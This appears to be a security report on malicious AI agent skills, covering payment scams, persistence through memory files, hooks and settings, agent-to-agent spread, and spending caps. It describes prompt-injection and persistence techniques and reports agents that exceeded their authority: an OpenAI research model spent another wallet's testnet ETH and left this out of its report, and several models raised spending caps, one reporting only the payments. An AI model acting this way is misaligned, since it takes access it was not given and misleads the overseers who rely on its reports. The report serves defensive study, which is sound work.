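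The researchers built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. They tested it with 26 models, and four paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.3 70B. This rate of about 15% shouldn't be read as the chance that an agent in ordinary use would pay. The researchers told the agent to work independently and choose its own tools, but didn't tell it when it could spend money. Many real agents would have a spending limit or ask the user first.

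A spending limit might not stop this scam. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that he suspects the attackers chose payments of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' usual limits. A cap would still protect each user from a large loss, but the scam could be profitable, since 10,000 payments of $3 total $30,000.

Zscaler also tested a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. In this test, the agent had no payment tools and only had to judge which sites were trustworthy. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Neither was among the four models that paid. When Zscaler included the real DeBank site, no model accepted the fake one. An agent that pays only known recipients has a similar advantage, because it can check an unknown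 recipient's claims against a reliable reference.

The published accounts of the Bankr incidents don't mention a skill, and Zscaler's test used a purpose-built payment agent. But a payment skill would create the same "destructive toxic flow" in any agent that browses the web.

### Unauthorised spending without an attacker

An agent can misuse money even when nobody is trying to make it. On 26 June 2026, a research model at OpenAI spent testnet ETH from a wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, after expanding its monitoring, and disclosed it in October. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) summarises the company's report.

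The model belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family and was in internal training. Its task involved revising a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and deploying smart contracts (programs that a blockchain network stores and executes). It was working on Sepolia, a network for testing Ethereum software with tokens that have no market value. Deploying a contract there still costs a fee in those tokens. OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any wallet it might find.

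The model first tried to get free test tokens and failed. It then wrote a script that generated accounts from recovery phrases developers commonly use, and checked the balances of 362 addresses. One had enough, so the model used that wallet's private key to pay the fee. Its recorded reasoning shows that it considered whether this was permissible and decided it was, because the phrase was public and the tokens had no real value. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, it also regarded the funds as "abandoned". When it reported that the task was complete, it did not mention whose tokens it had used.

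The harm was small. Anyone who knew the phrase could have spent the tokens, and their unidentified owner lost nothing of market value. The same actions on Ethereum's main network would have taken real money, as the Free Press Journal notes, but the model might not have acted the same way there, since its justification depended partly on the tokens being worthless.

But that justification is also worrying. OpenAI warns in its report, as quoted by The Block, that a model can put "its own judgment about likely harm" in place of the owner's consent. Using someone's property without permission is wrong even if it causes no damage. A model that weighs harm instead of permission will also sometimes misjudge the harm. In this case, the model left the wallet out of its final report, so a user who relied on that report would have had no reason to check.

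The model used no skill. It started without financial access and obtained some with a script and an internet connection, which many agents also have. An honest skill could put an agent in the same position if it required a paid step and the user had not provided a way to pay. The ranking above would then understate the risk, because it counts only credentials the agent can already reach.

### Malware found and losses confirmed

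The confirmed losses in these cases come from Bankr, which acknowledged both thefts. Most of the evidence about skills shows malware rather than stolen money. OpenSourceMalware counts skills and downloads but reports no stolen sums. ESET saw a skill that charged for an unfinished feature, but doesn't say how many people paid. The wallet in the scam Zscaler described did receive payments, but they are weak evidence of losses from that scam because they were larger than the amount the site requested and may have come from earlier attacks.

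Download counts are a poor measure of losses. The busiest ClawHub account had almost 7,000 downloads, some of which may have come from researchers or automated programs. A download did harm only if a person or agent also ran the fake prerequisite. If that happened after one download in a hundred, about 70 computers would have been infected, and only some would have held anything worth stealing.

Skills may still have cost people money. A thief can wait weeks before using a stolen key, and by then the victim may not connect the loss with a skill. This kind of malware also spreads in other ways, so even a victim who finds it may not know where it came from. ESET, for example, found a search advertisement that led Mac users to instructions for installing a password stealer. Security companies mostly examine files and network traffic, which show what a program tries to steal but not what the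 thief later spends.

Letssendit would be one of the easier cases to measure because the agents sent SOL to the operator on a public blockchain, where anyone with the operator's wallet addresses could add up the transfers.

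## How a skill's changes outlast the session

Someone who discovers that a skill is harmful will probably delete its folder. This removes the skill's instructions and scripts but doesn't undo changes the skill made elsewhere on the computer. After uninstalling the skill, the user can find the changes that still matter by checking which ones remain active.

### System modification and persistence

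A system modification is a lasting change to the host, whether or not it leaves anything running. Persistence is any change that lets code run or instructions take effect again after the session ends or the skill that made the change is removed. A skill can cause either one without the other.

Suppose the bookkeeper's invoice skill turns off her laptop's firewall. The firewall stays off after she deletes the skill, but the change doesn't cause anything to run, so it is a system modification and not persistence. Now suppose the skill instead adds a note to her agent's memory, telling it to send a copy of each new invoice to an outside address. This is persistence alone, because the operating system is unchanged but the agent may follow the note next month. A startup item that launches a hidden program whenever she logs in is both a system modification and persistence.

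The uninstall test detects persistence but can miss other lasting harm. A skill that only turned off the firewall leaves nothing running after it's uninstalled, but the laptop is still easier to attack. Ransomware is worse. Li and colleagues recount that in December 2025 the research group Cato CTRL demonstrated a skill that posed as a GIF converter and encrypted the user's files. Deleting that skill wouldn't unlock the files, even if no part of it ever ran again.

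Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples of system modification all concern the host, so Snyk's 7.6% rate for that category on ClawHub is weak evidence of how many skills change an agent's memory.

### Persistence in the operating system

Legitimate software often has to run without anyone starting it, such as a backup program that copies files every night. Operating systems provide several ways to arrange this, and a malicious skill can use the same ones.

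| Place | What triggers it | Privilege needed | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup item | The user logs in | The user's own account, or an administrator's if the item affects every user | Deleting the item and the program it starts |
| Scheduled job | A set time or interval | The user's own account for her own jobs | Deleting the job and stopping any copy that is already running |
| Service (a background program that the system manages) | Usually the computer starting up | Usually an administrator's account | Stopping and disabling the service, then deleting its program |
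| Shell settings (commands that run when a terminal opens) | Someone opens a terminal window | The user's own account | Deleting the added lines and closing open terminals |
| Added login key | The attacker connects from another computer | The user's own account, on a machine that accepts remote logins | Deleting the key and ending any open connection |

Only a service usually needs an administrator's password. A skill can normally make the other four changes with the authority it inherits.

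Deleting the skill's folder sometimes breaks these arrangements by accident. A startup item mostly records where a program is. If the program is a script inside the skill's folder, the item remains after the folder is deleted but has nothing to start. If the program is anywhere else, it still runs at the next login.

A login key doesn't need anything to run on the laptop until the attacker connects, so a list of running programs would look normal. Changing the account's password wouldn't cancel the key. Most home and office laptops don't accept logins from the internet, so this method is more dangerous on servers.

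Guo and colleagues tested whether skills can make such changes in practice. They had a language model write malicious skills, ran each one with a coding agent in an isolated container, and recorded its effects on files, programs and the network. Of 161 skills with code for persisting on the host, 144 produced at least one of the intended effects, some after the model had revised them. The method works on a machine with no further protection, but the experiment didn't measure how often attackers use it.

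Of the 703 malicious skills that the same researchers collected from ClawHub, 607 relied on a false prerequisite, a separate program that the skill claims to need. That program stays on the computer when the user deletes the skill. If it has created a startup item, it will run again. If it ran once to steal passwords and then stopped, nothing is still running, but the attacker has the passwords. The figure of 607 therefore doesn't show how many skills left something running.

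### Persistence in the agent's own files

A language model does not remember earlier sessions by itself. An agent appears to remember because its software saves text in files and loads it into later sessions. A skill that can edit those files can influence the agent in later sessions without changing the operating system's startup items.

Memory files hold notes from earlier work, such as the month the firm's tax year ends. Standing instruction files hold rules the user wants the agent to follow every time. *Bad Memory* (2026) gives CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in Codex as examples. OpenClaw also has an identity file, SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character and purpose. Text in any of these files can affect sessions in which the skill never runs. Li and colleagues point out that the agent cannot tell an entry the user wrote from one a skill inserted, so they consider deleting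 a malicious skill insufficient.

*What's the 'Matter' with Skills?* (Evans, 2026) reports that a memory planted by a skill remained after the skill was deleted in a test by the security company HiddenLayer. There is less evidence from real attacks. *Bad Memory* reports that Snyk documented a campaign in which malicious ClawHub skills altered SOUL.md and MEMORY.md. Li and colleagues cite Snyk only for identifying this method and advising users to inspect such files, so it is unclear how many published skills have done this.

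A hook is a command that the agent's software runs at a particular event, such as the start of a session. Developers use hooks to prepare the work environment, load credentials and check tool versions, according to the security company Tenable. But ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* notes that a skill can also create hooks that send data to an outside server each time the agent uses a tool. The software runs hooks directly, so the model cannot refuse. A skill can store hooks in the agent's settings, where they remain after the user deletes the skill.

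Other settings can persist without containing a command. Check Point Research found that a setting in a downloaded project could make Claude Code send all its traffic, including login tokens, through an attacker's server. Later versions fix this flaw. Li and colleagues note that it came from a mistake in one product, not from the skill format.

Some agents also have their own scheduled tasks, in which the agent periodically reads a list of things to check and acts on it. Unlike a scheduled job in the operating system, such a task can run only while the agent's software is running. But a personal assistant like OpenClaw may run all day, and the task can start with nobody at the keyboard.

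Finally, one skill can install another. The second skill has its own folder and description, so uninstalling the first leaves it in place. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) describes an attack that added a skill to RedAmon, a platform on which AI agents carry out security tests. The skill's description then appeared in the prompt before every user request. The platform stored the skill in a database, separately from the containers in which its agents ran, so it survived restarts and even a complete rebuild of the software images.

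Some agents write new skills themselves, based on records of their past tasks. *SkillJack* (2026) tested what happens when those records contain planted instructions. The researchers let an agent turn the records into skills, then deleted the records and ran the same 25 tasks again. The harmful behaviour appeared in ten tasks before the deletion and eight after it, which the paper reports as an 80% persistence rate. In one of the systems tested, a model acting as a judge recognised every original record as harmful but only 44.4% of the skills derived from them. Someone who deletes a bad record could therefore leave behind a harmful skill that is harder to recognise.

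Removing a skill from a registry undoes even less than uninstalling it. In July 2026, a malicious skill on skills.sh reached more than 1.7 million installations, according to Li and colleagues. The hosting platforms took it down within twelve hours of learning about it, but copies remained on users' machines, in other code repositories and on sites that had mirrored the listing. The skill format provides no way to recall installed copies, so every part of the skill could still work for most of those users.

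### Why text alone can persist

A program persists when something causes the computer to run it again. Text persists when something causes the model to read it again, and an agent's software does this routinely. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the process as three events:

*W* ≺ *R* ≺ *A*

*W* is the moment when the attacker's text enters a file, *R* is a later moment when the software adds that text to the model's input, and *A* is a harmful action that follows. The symbol ≺ means "happens before". Weeks may pass between *W* and *R*, possibly with other work in between.

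In the bookkeeper's case, *W* is the skill adding its note about invoices to the memory file, *R* is the agent loading its memory at the start of next month's session, and *A* is the agent sending an invoice to the attacker. The bookkeeper has given the agent permission to write notes, read them and send files, so a control that examines each event separately may find nothing wrong. This kind of persistence needs both the write and the read, so Zha and Wang seem to overstate the difference when they conclude that reading is more dangerous than writing for an agent because the text does nothing until the model reads it.

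Security software on the host has the same difficulty. Antivirus tools look for known malicious programs and for suspicious changes, such as new services. An agent adding a sentence to a notes file it edits every day involves neither. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* contrasts this with a conventional trojan, which might install a service or write itself into the Windows registry. It adds that security products often overlook the agent because it is legitimate software.

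The later action may be easier to detect than the edit. ThreatDown, which sells security software, reports that its own product raised alerts when Codex and Claude Code used malicious skills, for example when Codex captured the screen. A bookkeeping agent would stand out if it suddenly took screenshots, but probably not if it emailed an invoice, since that may be part of its job.

Agents with long memories save space by cutting old entries, summarising them, or retrieving only those that seem relevant, but planted text can also survive this process. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested an attack on such memories and found that none of these methods reliably removed malicious instructions. The agent could still appear useful on ordinary tasks, so its user might see no reason to check.

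Where saved text enters the model's context affects the risk. Zha and Wang examined three open-source agent frameworks and found 31 kinds of saved content that could carry planted instructions. Five entered the system prompt. The other 26, including lists of scheduled tasks, entered the user's side of the conversation, where models followed the planted instructions more often, probably because they learn to treat text there as a request. The paper describes the rates only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown.

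Guo and colleagues tested 47 skills that tried to establish persistence through written instructions, without malicious code, and 45 passed their check. For attacks of this type, however, the check also counted a skill as a success if the agent recognised the attack and refused. The result therefore confirms that the 45 skills contained a recognisable attack, but it does not measure how often agents obeyed.

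### The project-init skill

Guo and colleagues found a skill called project-init among the 703 they collected. Its setup script adds a hook to Claude Code's settings. From then on, each new session downloads and runs code from an address the attacker controls, even if the user never uses project-init again.

Suppose the bookkeeper used project-init once and then deleted it. The hook would still work, because it is in the settings file and the code it runs comes from the internet. Restarting the laptop wouldn't help, because the hook would run in the next session. She wouldn't find it among her startup items or scheduled jobs, because it is triggered by Claude Code rather than the operating system.

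Deleting the hook would stop further downloads but would not undo the effects of earlier ones. She couldn't identify those effects from the hook alone, because the attacker can change, between sessions, the code it downloads. One session might have copied her passwords, and another might have added a startup item. The startup item would add host persistence to the agent-state persistence the attack began with.

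How widely such a hook applies depends on where the skill puts it. Claude Code applies settings in the user's home folder to every project, and settings in a project's folder only to that project. If the project is shared, a hook in its settings could also reach colleagues who never installed the skill.

Skills like project-init seem to be rare. Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) target the agent's sessions, identity or instructions instead of the host. That share is a poor guide to the future. Two accounts produced 81% of the sample, so the share mostly reflects the habits of a few attackers, and the collection began with skills that someone had already reported. Most scanners also detect attacks on the agent poorly, so more of these skills may have gone unnoticed.

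### Moltbook's heartbeat

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Its skill included a "heartbeat", a set of instructions that the agent follows every few hours without supervision. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show that the first step is to check whether Moltbook has published a new version of the skill. If it has, the agent downloads the new files and saves them over the old ones, including the heartbeat instructions, so each version can determine what the next check will do.

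An innocent explanation for this design is that Moltbook's site was changing and automatic updates keep agents compatible with it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the operator could have sent harmful instructions at any time to "hijack its entire user base of 1.5 million users", though they do not accuse it of doing so. Anyone who broke into the website could have done the same. The figure is best read as an upper limit, since some users' agents may not have run the heartbeat or obeyed the instructions.

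A later experiment suggests the concern is realistic. Li and colleagues describe a skill that researchers at Air Security released in June 2026. Its files contained nothing malicious, but its instructions sent the agent to a documentation page that the researchers controlled. After the skill passed review and people installed it, the researchers changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The same group scanned 142,836 published skills and found 17,822 that relied on at least one outside source of instructions that could change without warning. Many of these skills may check the source only when a user needs them, whereas Moltbook's heartbeat checked on a schedule.

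The heartbeat counts as persistence because it acts again after the session ends. It differs from project-init's hook in that the agent saves the heartbeat file inside the skill's own folder. Deleting that folder removes both the instructions and the update mechanism, so nothing continues to act if no other file refers to Moltbook.

That answer could change if the agent has a separate entry in its own schedule telling it to check Moltbook, because it could then download the instructions again. It could also change if an earlier version of the heartbeat told the agent to change something outside the folder. The user can't rule this out by reading the current files, because each update overwrites the one before it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to leave updates to the registries rather than build skills that update themselves.

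### Spread from one agent to another

Agents exchange messages and work on shared files, so text that persists in one agent could reach others. Researchers have demonstrated this several times.

Olejnik's *Supply-chain risk of agentic AI* describes a harmless skill he built that copies itself to other computers the user's account can already log in to. He calls it "worm-like" because, unlike a traditional worm, it can't act on a new machine until a person or an automated process runs Claude Code there. That would not delay it much in a company where programmers use Claude Code every day. Deleting the skill from the first laptop would leave the copies on the other machines.

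Zha and Wang also ran a test that needed no human action after the first message. An agent read the message, saved its instructions in a file and reloaded them at its next scheduled task. It then posted them in a shared channel, where another agent picked them up. The instructions passed through three agents in each of the three frameworks, and also from one framework to another. The researchers ran everything on their own accounts. They withheld the frameworks' names while the developers worked on fixes, which makes the results hard for others to check.

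A test of permissions shows that persistence and spread are separate problems. When researchers stopped an agent from sending messages, the instructions stayed in its files but didn't reach other agents. When they stopped it from writing files, the instructions still reached other agents but didn't persist. Preventing both persistence and spread required blocking both permissions, which left the agent unable to do its ordinary work.

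Zha and Wang attribute the spread mainly to how agents are designed, not to any particular model, because both models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time. Two small models are too few to support that conclusion. *Mind Viruses* (2026), by Vassilis Papadopoulos, McNair Shah and colleagues, found clear differences between models. The researchers, some at Anthropic, evolved text that encourages an agent to pass it on, then released it among agents in a simulation.

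Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, describes a test with a chain of agents modelled on OpenClaw. Each agent had its own sandbox but kept its memory and identity files between sessions. Of the attempts to pass the text on, 88% went through the identity file, SOUL.md, and 55% of those infected the next agent. The other 12% went through ordinary working files and succeeded about 17% of the time. In another test, four texts that called for specific actions all made it through 20 agents in a row, even though the researchers deleted everything except SOUL.md at each step.

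But Claude Sonnet 4.6 found such a text in its own SOUL.md, deleted it and warned the agent it was communicating with. Accounts of the study differ on whether more capable models resist better. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* (2026) says the most advanced models tended to resist better, with exceptions, while Xakep reports almost no correlation between capability and resistance. Agents with an empty identity file were the easiest to infect, and those with a queue of coding tasks passed the text on less often.

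A one-paragraph warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all of the spread. The researchers tried more than 150 variations against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the warning in place, and none infected more than one agent in the chain. *Mind Viruses* plausibly explains this by noting that the texts died out unless they included an explicit and central instruction to pass them on, which a warned model can easily recognise. An attacker might find subtler texts than the researchers did. According to IBTimes UK, the researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

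Li and colleagues found no documented case of a skill spreading from agent to agent in real use. The closest examples are two ClawHub skills, moltbookagent and publish-dist, which came from a different author than Moltbook's own skill. Guo and colleagues found that both skills rewrite the agent's purpose and instruct it to spread a "Project Exodus" to other agents. Both were still available when Snyk published its study in February 2026. They show that someone wanted a skill to spread, but there is no evidence that either one did.

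Attackers have already used ordinary software packages to gain persistence through agents. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* describes five packages that ran a hidden program during installation and included a hook that runs when a Claude Code session starts. A worm called Mini Shai-Hulud used a similar hook and actually spread. It began when attackers took over the account of someone who maintained popular npm packages, according to Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*. When a programmer opened an infected project in Claude Code, the hook ran a program that searched more than 130 file locations for credentials without showing anything on the screen.

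The worm Mini Shai-Hulud, which is not a skill, spreads by adding files to the GitHub projects it can reach, as Backslash Security explains. It spreads through this code, not by persuading one agent to infect another. The files include settings for Claude Code and the code editor VS Code, so opening the project in either program can start the worm again. Removing the original package from a programmer's laptop therefore doesn't remove the worm from her projects, and a colleague who downloads one of them can start it by opening the project in either program.

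## Why money access and persistence are worse together

A spending cap limits how much a compromised skill can take in a day, but it doesn't limit the number of days. Persistence can give the skill many more of them. The argument that the combination is worse than either power alone runs as follows:

1. A compromised skill can spend the user's money up to some limit.
2. Persistence lets it spend up to that limit repeatedly, even after the user deletes the skill.
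3. A skill that can change files or settings may also be able to change the limit.
4. The possible loss is therefore larger than money access or persistence would allow alone.

### How the loss grows

Let *B* be the balance the agent can reach, *D* the daily limit, and *T* the number of days until someone discovers the spending and stops it. Then:

loss ≤ min(*B*, *D* × *T*)

In an invented example, the bookkeeper's agent makes small purchases from an account that holds $20,000, with a limit of $50 a day.

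| What a compromised skill can do | Most the firm can lose directly |
|---|---|
| Persist for 30 days with no access to money | $0 |
| Spend for one day | $50 |
| Spend for 30 days | $1,500 |
| Raise the limit, then spend | $20,000 |

At $50 a day, the $20,000 account would last 400 days, so the loss depends much more on how soon the bookkeeper notices than on the balance. A skill that can raise the limit doesn't need persistence, because it could take the whole balance the same afternoon. Persistence and a raised limit are separate routes to a bigger loss, but the same write access can allow both. A skill that can add a startup item to the laptop can also edit a spending limit that the agent keeps in a file there.

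*D* and *T* also affect each other, because an attacker who takes less each day may go unnoticed for longer. Suppose the bookkeeper would spot a daily $50 charge after 30 days but overlook a daily $5 charge for a year. The smaller charge would then cost the firm $1,825 and the larger one $1,500. The $3 licence fee in the scam that Zscaler found is small enough to go unnoticed in this way.

### Spending up to the limit, day after day

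Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, offers a wallet for agents with limits of this kind. Snyk's *use-agent-wallet* (2026) gives the money flag W009 to a skill that sets up and manages this wallet. According to Circle's documentation, the company checks each payment against caps per transaction, day, week and month, and rejects any that exceeds one. If the user sets no limit, the default is 100 USDC a month.

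A monthly cap limits the losses from a persistent skill better than a daily cap does. If the firm's account also had a monthly cap of $100, a skill spending $50 a day would reach it on the second day. Over thirty days, the firm would lose $100 instead of $1,500, or $200 if those days fell across two monthly periods.

However, the caps apply only to USDC and its euro counterpart, EURC, not to everything in the wallet. They also don't cancel existing allowances, which are permissions recorded on the blockchain that let someone else take tokens from the wallet. Circle counts a new allowance at its full amount, so a skill can't pass off a large one as a small payment. But whoever holds an old allowance can use it without going through Circle's checks. The allowance can outlast the skill that requested it, and it leaves nothing on the laptop for the bookkeeper to find. The formula then understates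 the possible loss by up to the amount of the allowance.

Repeated spending also requires continued access to the wallet. A login to Circle's wallet lasts 28 days, which would limit the loss in the invented example to $1,400 if nobody logged in again. But a firm that uses the wallet every week will log in again, and a hidden instruction could then resume spending. Stopping the spending may take longer than discovering it, because logging out affects only one machine, according to the trade site Stablecoin Insider, so the user must log out on every machine that has used the wallet.

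Attackers can get paid more than once without persistence. A malicious skill that the user never deletes can spend whenever the agent loads it, and a dishonest seller can charge twice without planting anything on the user's computer. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once, and repeat charges and quotes above the list price together made up 79% of these incidents. Persistence helps an attacker most after the user has deleted the skill and believes the problem is over.

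### Whether an agent can raise its own limit

A skill with write access can change the limit if it is stored in a file on the laptop. Circle keeps its limits on its own servers, so editing a local file doesn't change them, and the wallet's owner has to confirm any change with a one-time code emailed by Circle. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this protects the owner when her agent can also read her email, which is common with personal assistants.

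The researchers, from Cornell Tech and Yale, built an agent with access to an inbox, the web and a Circle wallet that initially held 10 USDC of real money. They capped the agent's spending at 0.01 USDC a day. The standing instructions told the agent to obey only the user, to treat emails as information, and to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints. The user never mentioned the cap or how to change it. They tried ten models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT, Gemini and Claude families, running each one 20 times in each of three tests.

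| The agent's task | What the attacker did | Models that raised the cap at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each | Nothing | 9 of 10 |
| Pay the same invoices | Sent an email encouraging the agent to raise the cap | 7 of 10 |
| Summarise the inbox | Posed as the user by email and asked for a payment | 5 of 10, all of which also paid the attacker |

In the test behind the nine-in-ten figure, the agents removed the cap when it blocked their task. Nobody tricked them into doing so, although PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) leads with that figure. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never removed the cap. It paid up to the limit and told the user which invoices remained.

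The attacker's encouragement made little difference to the agents that paid invoices. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap less often when they received the hostile email, because they recognised it as a likely prompt injection and left the decision to the user. When the task was only to summarise the inbox, the Qwen and DeepSeek models often paid the attacker and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so once, while the GPT and Claude models mostly resisted. Breckenridge and colleagues found no strong link between a model's capability and how often it raised the cap.

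In one run without an attacker, Claude Sonnet 5 needed 0.03 USDC to pay the invoices but raised the daily cap to 5 USDC. The wallet held 2.82 USDC at the time, so the cap (*D*) now exceeded the balance (*B*) and no longer protected any of it. The agent told the user about the change and offered to reverse it. In a run with the hostile email, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the cap and reported only that it had paid the invoices. A user who relied on that report would leave the higher cap in place, and any later session or other skill could use it.

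A model that raises the cap in only 5% of runs has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of doing so at least once in 20 runs, so the result doesn't mean that nine models usually do this. It also doesn't prove that Claude Opus 5.5 never would, since zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. For persistence, though, "at least once in 20 runs" is roughly the right threshold, because a harmful instruction that returns in 20 sessions has 20 chances to work, and the attacker may need only one. Applying the 64% figure to sessions treats them as independent, which probably overstates the risk, because a model that rejects a text once is likely to reject it again.

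The study has other limits. It involved one company's wallet and tiny sums, and a model might be more careful with $20,000 than with three cents. In the invoice task, the researchers told the agent it was running without human supervision, which may have encouraged it to solve the problem alone. They also refined their hostile emails until they found versions that worked on as many models as possible. The tests didn't involve skills or persistence, so the results support the third premise but not the whole argument.

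Breckenridge and colleagues also prove that the weakness extends beyond email. Suppose the user and the payment service share no secret in advance, and every message between them passes through a machine that the agent fully controls. The agent can then simulate the user's side of the exchange, including the "yes". The service receives exactly what it would from a real approval, so if it accepts real approvals, it must accept forged ones too. Full control of the machine is a strong assumption, and the agents in the experiments had much less control, but a skill with administrator rights on a laptop might come close.

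The researchers told Circle about their results on 22 September 2026 and report that the company then added a warning to its documentation. Circle now advises users to enter the code themselves and never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email account. This is good advice, but it relies on the user to keep the agent away from the inbox, and a skill might still reach the inbox through a saved login.

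### When the attacker can take everything at once

The argument is much weaker for a stolen private key, because the thief has good reason to move the whole balance at once, before the owner notices. Spending limits may not apply. Stablecoin Insider reports that private keys imported into Circle's software bypass the company's spending policies. The loss then reaches *B* on the first day, regardless of *T*.

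The large losses on record fit this pattern. The attacker who manipulated Grok took about $150,000 in tokens with a single instruction. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Reports treated the transfer as an error, and it did not require anything to persist after the session.

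On this view, persistence adds only later deposits to the loss. It may add even less, because a thief with the key can take later deposits to the same wallet without leaving anything on the owner's computer. Persistence adds to the loss mainly if the owner creates a new wallet on the infected machine, where a hidden program can copy the new key as well. This is a good reason to follow Bankr's advice to victims to create the new wallet on a clean device.

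The objection holds for private keys and for exchange keys that can withdraw without a limit, but not for a capped card or wallet, where the attacker has to come back to get more. It also assumes that the money is already there when the attacker arrives. Suppose the bookkeeper installs a malicious skill in January, deletes it in February and gives her agent a payment account in March. A thief in January would have found no payment account to rob, but an instruction the skill left in the agent's memory could still redirect a payment in March.

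### Toxic flows that span sessions

The inbox test in the Cornell Tech and Yale study is an example of a destructive toxic flow, which Invariant Labs warns about. These flows combine untrusted content with a tool whose actions can't be undone. The attack begins when the agent reads the content for an unrelated task, such as summarising the inbox. A single tool can also supply both the content and the irreversible action, as a payment app might if it displays the messages that strangers attach to transfers.

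Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* discusses a related flow that leaks private data instead of destroying something. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools.) Snyk reports that in real incidents the dangerous elements tend to appear together "inside a single agent execution". If that were always so, the bookkeeper could protect herself by reading outside documents and making payments in separate sessions.

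Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on a similar idea. It lists three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An unsupervised agent should have no more than two of them within one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should either start a new session with a fresh context or pass a reliable check, such as a person's approval.

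Persistence can defeat this separation. Suppose that on Monday the bookkeeper's agent reads new invoices in a session with no access to the firm's accounts. Hidden text in one invoice leads it to save a note that a supplier has changed banks. On Friday, in a new session, the agent pays suppliers without opening any outside documents. It loads its memory as usual, finds the note and pays the attacker. Neither session seems to break Meta's rule, but Friday's context was not fresh, because it contained text from a stranger. The rule still works if the developer counts saved memory as untrusted input. An agent with both a memory and a payment account would then need approval for its payments, which makes it much less convenient.

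*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) defines an attack in which the attacker can't edit the agent's memory directly and can only plant an instruction in text that the agent reads in normal use. The attacker doesn't have to know what the user will ask for later, or be present when the instruction takes effect. The instruction can still work if the agent has summarised the text in the meantime.

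*MemHarmBench* (2026) illustrates the result with an expense summary. An agent stores a malicious instruction from an outside note, and someone then removes the note. In a later session the agent completes the summary the user asked for, but names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. No money moves, and a user who checked only whether the summary was finished would miss the change. A Princeton blog post describes a similar attack that does move money. An attacker sends a cryptocurrency agent called Eliza a false standing instruction to transfer all tokens to the attacker's address. Days later, a different user requests a legitimate transaction, and the agent sends the funds to the attacker.

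Skills can pass instructions to one another through the files they leave behind. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested seven agent configurations in 1,890 runs, and the attacks succeeded in 46.7% to 77.4% of runs, depending on the configuration. In 44.1% of all runs, the agent completed the user's task and the attack followed its full intended path from one session to the next. Clearing the conversation between sessions didn't reliably help, because the harmful text remained in the files. These rates cover security violations in general, so they don't measure the chance of a fraudulent payment.

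Other evidence suggests that payments are harder to redirect, at least with newer models. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku in charge of a test wallet and gave each six tasks that contained prompt injections. Eight of the 12 attempts failed because the model ignored the injection or declined the request. Haiku reported that it tried to follow the injection in two others, but a safety filter in the agent's software stopped it. In the remaining two, one for each model, the model proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a service that claims to move tokens between blockchains), but a list of approved addresses outside the agent's control blocked it. The models knew that they were working on a test network, which may have made them more careful. Each injection also arrived in the current task, not from the agent's own memory.

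## Limiting what an agent can spend

A list of approved addresses blocked both deposits to the fake bridge because the models could not edit it. A spending limit can hold against a compromised skill only if it is also external, meaning that neither the agent nor its skills can alter the component that enforces it. Whether a limit is external depends mostly on where it is enforced.

| Where the limit sits | What enforces it | Could a compromised skill change it? |
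|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The model, if it complies | Yes, by adding text that the model believes or obeys |
| A skill's code | The skill's own script | Yes, and other skills can go around it |
| A settings file on the computer | The agent's software | Yes, if the user's account can edit the file |
| A wallet service or bank | The company's servers | Only by acting as the account's owner |
| A smart contract | The blockchain network | Only with the key that controls the contract's terms, or through a flaw in the contract |

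An instruction never to spend more than $50 prevents some accidental overspending, but it relies on the model's uneven judgement of everything in its context. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested how Google's consumer assistant handled a merchant's claim in favour of the more expensive of two products. The assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but recommended the expensive product in all 12 trials when it fetched the same claim from a web page. It never recommended that product when the page left the claim out.

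Suppose the bookkeeper installs a payment skill whose script refuses any payment above $200. The check works only while the agent pays through that script. Another skill could have the agent contact the payment service directly with the same key, and an update to the payment skill could remove the check. Putting the limit in a settings file on an ordinary laptop is no safer unless an administrator locks the file, and a skill that gets administrator rights could unlock it.

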